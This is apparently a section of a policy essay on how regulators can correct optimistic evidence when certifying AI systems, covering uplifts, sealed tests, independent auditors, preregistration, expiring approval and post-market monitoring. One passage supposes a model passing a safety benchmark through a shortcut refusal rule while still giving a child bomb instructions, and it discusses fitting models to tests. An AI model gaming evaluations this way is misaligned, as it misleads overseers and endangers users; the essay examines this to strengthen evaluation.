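### Where the uplift comes from

Planners of large public projects already make this kind of correction, which they call an uplift. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the method, reference class forecasting. A planner finds a group of similar finished projects, works out how far their real costs exceeded the forecasts, and raises the new forecast accordingly. Flyvbjerg calls this an "outside view" because it relies on the results of other projects instead of the planner's judgement of this one. He blames bad forecasts on both honest optimism and deliberate misrepresentation, and the method can correct for either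 without anyone proving which one caused the error.

The British government had already introduced standard uplifts. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, based on a 2002 review of large public projects, recommends adding 2% to 24% to the estimated capital cost of a standard building, and 10% to 200% for equipment and development projects. A 200% uplift triples the estimate, like the factor of three above. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) built on this guidance for the Department for Transport. The *Green Book (2026)* still tells officials to adjust explicitly for optimism by raising estimates of costs and durations and lowering estimates of benefits.

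According to the UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* page, officials should base the adjustment on data from past or similar projects, and use the Treasury's generic percentages only when they have nothing better.

AI regulators have neither good data nor a generic figure. To set an uplift, they would need failure rates in trials and in use for many comparable products, with failure defined the same way in both. They would also need to know how often people used each product, and which version. Neither NHTSA's crash reports nor FDA's recall records provide all of this. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that engineers had missed the chance to document two decades of results from software in use.

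Google's eye-screening system in Thailand shows how much the definitions matter. The share of cases it missed in real-time use was about three times the share first reported for archived photographs, but only 0.6 times the share after the researchers corrected for errors in the answer key. The two studies also used different thresholds for disease, so neither ratio is reliable.

### Does a test need a causal theory?

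*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) makes the more basic objection that a safety test supports a prediction only if a causal theory connects the two. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, Newton's laws imply that it will also protect them at lower speeds, where the forces are smaller. No such theory exists for deep learning, the method behind today's language models. These models learn whatever statistical patterns help them in training, and nobody can reliably say which patterns a given answer depends on.

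Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. In an invented benchmark, every dangerous request contains the word "help" and no safe request does. A model could get a perfect score by refusing any request containing "help", but still tell a child how to build a bomb if the child's request didn't include that word. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that no benchmark of any size can establish how a model will behave in future. They want regulators to require human oversight wherever a failure would be unacceptable.

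A statistician could reply that the rule of three applies however a system works, as long as the trials are independent and drawn at random from the cases the system will meet. If the toy mishandles one request in 1,000 because of the "help" rule, a random sample of 3,000 real requests has a 95% chance of including at least one such failure. The benchmark is misleading because someone wrote its questions by hand, and a larger random sample would be more informative.

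Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate a version of this reply and answer that developers will keep changing a model until it passes, fitting it to the test. Using a fresh sample for each version prevents the model from fitting particular questions, but an unreliable version can still pass by chance. If a developer submits ten versions that are each just bad enough to have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The evaluator therefore has to count the attempts and make the test stricter as they add up.

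The reply seems right about average failure rates, as long as the system and its use stay the same. But a random sample can't rule out failures too rare to appear in it, and an attacker may look for those failures. Crash testers can use physics to predict what happens at speeds they never tried, but someone testing a language model has no comparable way to predict how it will handle a new kind of request. Random sampling also requires real requests to sample from. Before any child has played with the toy, its developer can only test it on requests that someone made up or collected elsewhere.

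## How can certification correct for optimistic evidence?

Upper bounds and uplifts correct a developer's figure after the trial is over. Certification can also change how developers and evaluators run the trial, and it can require more evidence once a system is in use. Regulators already do several of these things for drugs and cars, but much less consistently for AI.

### Sealed tests

In a sealed test, the developer never sees the questions. An evaluator runs the system and reports the score, so the questions can't leak into training data and the developer can't tune the system to them. This only works if the evaluator uses its own computers or can trust the developer not to keep the questions sent to the system.

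NIST began such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Outside organizations contribute private datasets, developers submit models, and NIST tests the models and publishes their scores with measures of uncertainty. According to NIST (2026), AITE started with three tests and results from one model. It is supposed to grow to hundreds of tasks.

AITE is voluntary. NIST says it doesn't choose which systems to test, and it tests only those their owners submit. A developer who expects a bad score can decline to submit its system, so AITE removes the bias from leaked questions but leaves some of the bias from selection. A regulator could reduce selection bias further by requiring a sealed test for approval and limiting how many versions a developer may submit.

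Writing the questions takes the most work. The programmers who wrote FrontierCode's tasks spent more than 40 hours on each, so 100 such tasks would take one person about two years. Faulty answer keys may also go unnoticed for longer in a sealed test, because outsiders can't read the questions. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro partly because it could inspect them. Evaluators could have a second team check the questions before the test, and could publish the questions after retiring them.

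### Evaluators that the developer doesn't choose or pay

The best evidence on independent evaluators comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that are likely to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Under the rules, auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose the auditors and usually paid them less than it cost to take the measurements.

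In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. For a random half of the plants, they changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
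- They had a technical agency repeat a random sample of the measurements unannounced. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat was 20%.
- In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Under the new one, about 6% did. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about it.

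The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. AI regulators would benefit from knowing, because repeating a fifth of the tests would be much easier to introduce than a central payment system. But repeating a fifth may be quite effective by itself. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified all 15 reports and each had an independent 20% chance of a recheck, the chance that at least one would be rechecked is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96%.

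An auditor's false reading of a chimney's emissions is also easier to expose than an AI trial that overstates a system's reliability, because a second laboratory can measure the same chimney. Repeating an AI trial gives the same misleading result if the test cases were too easy, so the regulator would need to check both the score and how the evaluator chose the cases.

In Europe, a medical device maker normally chooses and pays the notified body that certifies its product. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, a theoretical paper, explains why a certifier's concern for its reputation may not protect buyers. Greater accuracy attracts sellers of good products but can drive away sellers of bad ones, who also pay fees, so a certifier may earn more by being less accurate. In the paper's model, adding a second certifier helps if each seller uses only one certifier, but can make the problem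 worse if sellers hold several certificates.

Assigning evaluators centrally removes their fear of losing customers, but a regulator can also become too close to the companies it regulates. Publishing the data lets outsiders check for mistakes. Quality Control Systems could check NHTSA's claim about Autosteer and crashes only after a court case made the agency release its data.

### Registering the protocol in advance

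A developer can register a trial's protocol before running it. The protocol states which version of the system the developer will test, on which cases, how many times, and what counts as a failure. The developer then has to report every run. This removes the bias that comes from publishing only the best run, switching to a more favorable outcome, or stopping when the results happen to look good.

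Medical researchers have registered trials for about two decades. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, after registration had become standard, only 2 did. This doesn't prove that registration caused the drop, because ordinary treatment for heart disease also improved over the period, which made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit.

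Registering trials helps less if nobody makes developers report the results. Many registered trials of AI devices, for example, have no results in the public registry. A developer can also run the trial privately first and register it only if the result is good. Drawing new test cases after registration makes a private trial less useful to the developer.

The FDA already reviews some test protocols for software updates in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a developer describes future changes to an AI device and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission. These plans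 commit the developer to a test before anyone knows the result. But the developer still runs the test, and can bias it by choosing convenient hospitals or easy patients unless the FDA insists on a better selection.

Registration costs little money, but it can reveal an unreleased product to competitors. A registry could keep each protocol secret until the product's release and then publish it with its original date.

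### Repeated runs and varied conditions

Certifiers can repeat a test to see whether a success was lucky, and change the wording or the tools to see whether it depended on the exact test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on draft US guidance for such testing, NIST AI 800-2, but no final version seems to have appeared. The final version will also be voluntary.

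In its comment on the draft, Princeton University objected that NIST treated the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision, and said repeated runs should be a basic requirement. It also wanted evaluators to ask agents how confident they are. It warned that faulty answer keys distort these confidence results particularly badly, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

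NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, has published its own best practices. They do not cover tests of agents and instead refer readers to the NIST draft and other documents. They also do not cover how to interpret results, although many overestimates come from misreading an accurate score.

Repeats have a cost, because an evaluator with a fixed budget can then afford fewer different questions. Suppose a model averages 80% and three-quarters of the variation in its results comes from differences between questions. An evaluator could spend 1,000 runs in several ways:

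| Use of 1,000 runs | Margin of error on average accuracy | Questions that measure consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, once each | ±2.5 points | none |
| 200 questions, five times each | ±5.0 points | 200 |
| 800 questions once, and 50 of them four more times | ±2.8 points | 50 |

The last option loses very little precision and still provides a rough measure of consistency. Its margin of error uses only the first run of each question. It looks like the best of the three for most certification tests.

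### Approval only for the conditions tested

A regulator can limit a system's approval to the kinds of cases included in its trial. This keeps the system away from the kinds of cases the trial left out, though it doesn't make the trial more representative.

Certifiers can approve a system for limited conditions first and relax the limits later, as car regulators have done. The first UN rules for cars that steer themselves without constant supervision, adopted in 2020, limited them to 60 km/h and to roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Two years later, regulators raised the speed limit to 130 km/h. These rules limited what the car itself could do, whereas for years Tesla's limits on Autosteer were mostly instructions in a manual, which many drivers ignored.

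The FDA clears a medical device for a stated use, but American doctors may use it in other ways. Software could enforce the limits, for example by rejecting scans from a machine it wasn't tested with. Some patients would then get no result, as in the Thai eye clinics. A regulator should therefore count refusals when it judges such a system, even if it doesn't treat them as errors.

### Checking a system at each site

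A hospital can test a system on its own patients before relying on it. This corrects for differences in patients, equipment and record-keeping like those that affected Epic's original sepsis model. The hospital can run the system without showing its alerts to staff at first, so that the alerts don't influence the diagnoses used to judge it.

The difficulty is finding enough ill patients. If the true sensitivity is 90%, a hospital needs about 35 of them to measure it to within 10 percentage points and about 140 to measure it to within 5. The number of patients it must follow depends on how common the disease is:

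| Patients who are ill | Patients needed for ±10 points | Patients needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 170 | 690 |
| 5% | 690 | 2,800 |
| 1% | 3,500 | 14,000 |

Someone also has to find out which of these patients were really ill, including the ones the system didn't flag. A large hospital could do this for a common disease in a few weeks, but a small clinic might need years for a rare one, so small sites would have to pool their data with similar ones.

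The United States is starting to collect such data centrally. ECRI (2026), a patient-safety nonprofit, announced on December 3 that the FDA had given it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that the project will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so the results will take some time.

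The hospitals that join may be better at managing AI than those that don't, which would make the devices look more reliable than they are nationally. An average over all hospitals could also hide one where a device works badly. Monitoring doesn't stop harm by itself. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

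### Approval that expires

Once a product is on the market, its developer has little reason to pay for a study that might show it doesn't work. Approval that expires unless the developer produces such a study gives the developer a reason to pay for one. It also shifts the burden of proof, since the regulator no longer has to show that the product should be withdrawn.

The drug Makena shows why the burden of proof matters. In 2011, the FDA gave it accelerated approval to prevent premature birth, on condition that the company ran another trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA didn't withdraw the approval until 2023. If the approval had expired automatically, the drug would have left the market years earlier.

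European regulators can conditionally approve a medicine for one year at a time. The EU AI Act limits a notified body's certificate to five years for AI in products covered by EU safety law and four years for other high-risk systems. Four or five years is a long time for software that may change every few months. Britain may soon use a shorter period. In a headline summary, Yesil reports that draft guidance gives five prostate imaging tools a two-year trial period instead of full adoption.

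If a good product's trial is late for innocent reasons, letting its certification expire could deprive patients of a useful tool and force hospitals to rebuild their procedures twice. A regulator can grant extensions, but if it always does, developers will stop taking the deadline seriously.

### Reports of failures, with usage figures

A 2021 NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance or automated driving. It doesn't require them to report how many miles the systems drove, so crash rates can't be calculated from these reports alone. NHTSA had to ask Tesla separately for its mileage in the inquiry into the Autopilot remedy.

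Medicine has the same gap. In August, ECRI (2026) expanded its network for reporting problems to collect and investigate AI errors in patient care. Suppose hospitals report 40 errors by a product they used a million times and 10 by a product they used 50,000 times. The second product made five times as many reported errors per use, even though its total was lower.

Usage figures aren't hard to collect, because most software can count how often people use it. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report the miles they drove and how often a human took over. But companies differed in which takeovers they counted, so the rates were hard to compare. Failure counts also depend on how companies detect failures, as with Tesla's automatic crash reports. Besides usage figures, regulators need one definition of failure and one method of detecting it.

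### Testing the fix

A recall or update should lower the failure rate, and with usage figures, regulators can check whether it has. This would guard against assuming that a problem is over once every car has the new software. After the Autopilot recall, NHTSA counted further crashes among cars with the update.

Such a check needn't take long if the improvement is large. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update has halved the crash rate, a regulator needs data from enough miles before the update to include about 50 crashes, and from the same number of miles after it. NHTSA had been identifying roughly 17 relevant Autopilot crashes a month, so three months of driving before the update and three months after it might have been enough. Detecting a 20% reduction would take about 350 crashes before the update, or 21 months of driving before it and 21 months after.

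A manufacturer could make the comparison fairer by sending the update to a random half of its cars a few weeks before the rest. The two groups would then drive in the same weather and traffic. Half the owners would wait longer for the fix, which is hard to justify if the defect is deadly and the fix is very likely to work. But companies often release software in stages anyway, and assigning cars to those stages at random would take almost no extra work.

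### Retiring worn-out benchmarks

Evaluators can also decide in advance when to stop using a benchmark, for example when it becomes saturated or an audit finds too many broken questions. For now, whoever uses a benchmark mostly decides when to drop it, which is why OpenAI could drop SWE-bench Verified while Anthropic kept it.

A new benchmark makes it harder to compare this year's systems with last year's. Evaluators can make this comparison easier by testing several systems on both benchmarks before dropping the old one. They can then publish the old questions so outsiders can look for faults that affected earlier decisions.

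### What current rules require

No major set of rules includes all these corrections:

| Rules | Before sale | After sale |
|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance | FDA reviews evidence that the developer supplies | Problem reports and recalls, with hospital monitoring in preparation |
| US vehicle standards | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | Crash reports without mileage, and recalls |
| EU vehicle approval | A national authority approves each type of vehicle | Authorities test some vehicles already on the market |
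| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The developer assesses most systems itself | The developer monitors the system and reports serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No approval | The European Commission can evaluate models |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Voluntary advice on running benchmarks | None |

European vehicle approval comes closest to an outside test before sale, but it has failed badly in the past. Manufacturers usually choose and pay the technical service that does the testing. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted installing software in its diesel cars that recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution only then. The cars had passed the official European test. Under rules that took effect in 2020, national authorities must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations. The Commission can also test vehicles itself and impose fines of up to €30,000 per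 vehicle. Even at that rate of checking, testing a single car can reveal a fault in the design or software, because the fault affects every car of the same type.

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are not yet in force. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Like the FDA, the Act lets developers include planned changes in the original assessment. Those changes don't need a new assessment, even if the system keeps learning after its release.

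The EU has moved faster on general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine their developers, The Next Web reported. This gives an outside evaluator access that doesn't depend on the developer's consent, but the Commission doesn't have to test a model before release. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes only voluntary arrangements in the United States. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for government tests of advanced models, and five leading developers had already agreed to let a government centre test theirs.

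The American rules for medical AI may change soon. In August, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The agency has also put AI on its list of guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

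### Does a certificate make users less careful?

Certification could also do harm if users who see a certificate stop checking the system's output. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarizes an online experiment with 644 people who used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using the system, participants who were told it was certified trusted it more than the others did (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87).

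Both differences were modest and faded with use. Afterwards, trust and vigilance depended mainly on how reliable the system had been. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, and that disappointment lowered their trust in it. But certification also made people more likely to follow an unreliable system's correct advice.

The fading of first impressions helps only users who can see a system's mistakes. Someone checking bacteria in an experiment may notice errors within minutes. A nurse using a screening system may never learn that it missed a patient's disease, so the nurse's first impression could last much longer.

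By contrast, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which seals generally didn't affect people's trust in an AI system, but raised it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but understood these least. If these results hold more widely, a respected regulator's certificate will affect users most, even if they misunderstand what it covers.

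A small loss of vigilance can cancel a large gain in reliability. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of cases and users catch 90% of them, so 0.1% of cases end in harm. Certification then forces the developer to halve the mistakes to 0.5%, but users relax and catch only 80%, so harm still occurs in 0.1% of cases. The measured differences in vigilance don't show how many mistakes people would miss, so nobody knows whether real certificates have an effect this large.

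A certificate might do less harm if it included the expected failure rate and the conditions under which the system was tested. A nurse would know to keep checking after reading "Expect about two errors in 100 scans, and more with older scanners," but not after seeing only a seal with a tick mark.

### Delay, staff and access

The most serious objection is that testing delays good products, and people may die while they wait. Kalra and Groves (2017), in the RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are much safer. In most of the futures they simulated, early release saved more lives. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), similarly warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

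Regulators don't know in advance which products are good. Suppose half of all new medical systems save 100 lives a year each, and the other half cause 40 deaths a year each because doctors rely on them and miss problems they would otherwise catch. Approving everything saves an average of 30 lives per system per year. Requiring a one-year trial that correctly identifies the good systems saves nobody in the first year and an average of 50 lives per system per year afterwards, counting rejected systems as zero. The trial saves more lives overall only if the approved systems stay in use until more than two and a half years after it begins.

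In this example, the trial is clearly worthwhile for a hospital product that lasts ten years, but not for a model that its developer will replace in six months. It makes more sense to approve short-lived models quickly for limited use and collect data from the first day. RAND's comparison also assumes that someone knows the cars are 10% safer. If the evidence is optimistic, cars that seem 10% safer might be more dangerous than human drivers.

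Regulators may also lack the staff to do all this. The FDA has authorized more than 1,600 AI devices, and retesting each one every year would be a huge task. Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants, and the experiment there relied on random checks of only a fifth of the measurements. But random checks need large penalties. If an exaggerated claim earns a developer $1 million and the regulator checks one claim in five, the penalty has to exceed $5 million to make exaggerating unprofitable, assuming the developer keeps the profit even when caught. Regulators can also concentrate on the riskiest products. The FDA's discussion paper proposes judging generative AI devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, an approach the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports.

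Developers could pay for the extra staff through fees, as they already do for FDA reviews. If the regulator sets the fee in advance and the developer can't take its business elsewhere, this creates less of a conflict of interest than hiring an auditor.

Lack of access is harder to fix with money. METR saw Anthropic's internal data, but the company still decided how much of the evidence the public could see. An evaluator with a legal right to the data could report its conclusion without the developer's permission, even if it had to leave out trade secrets. Some checks don't need the developer's help. Hospitals have the patient records needed to judge a diagnostic system, and if enough of them share their results, a regulator can measure how often the system fails.
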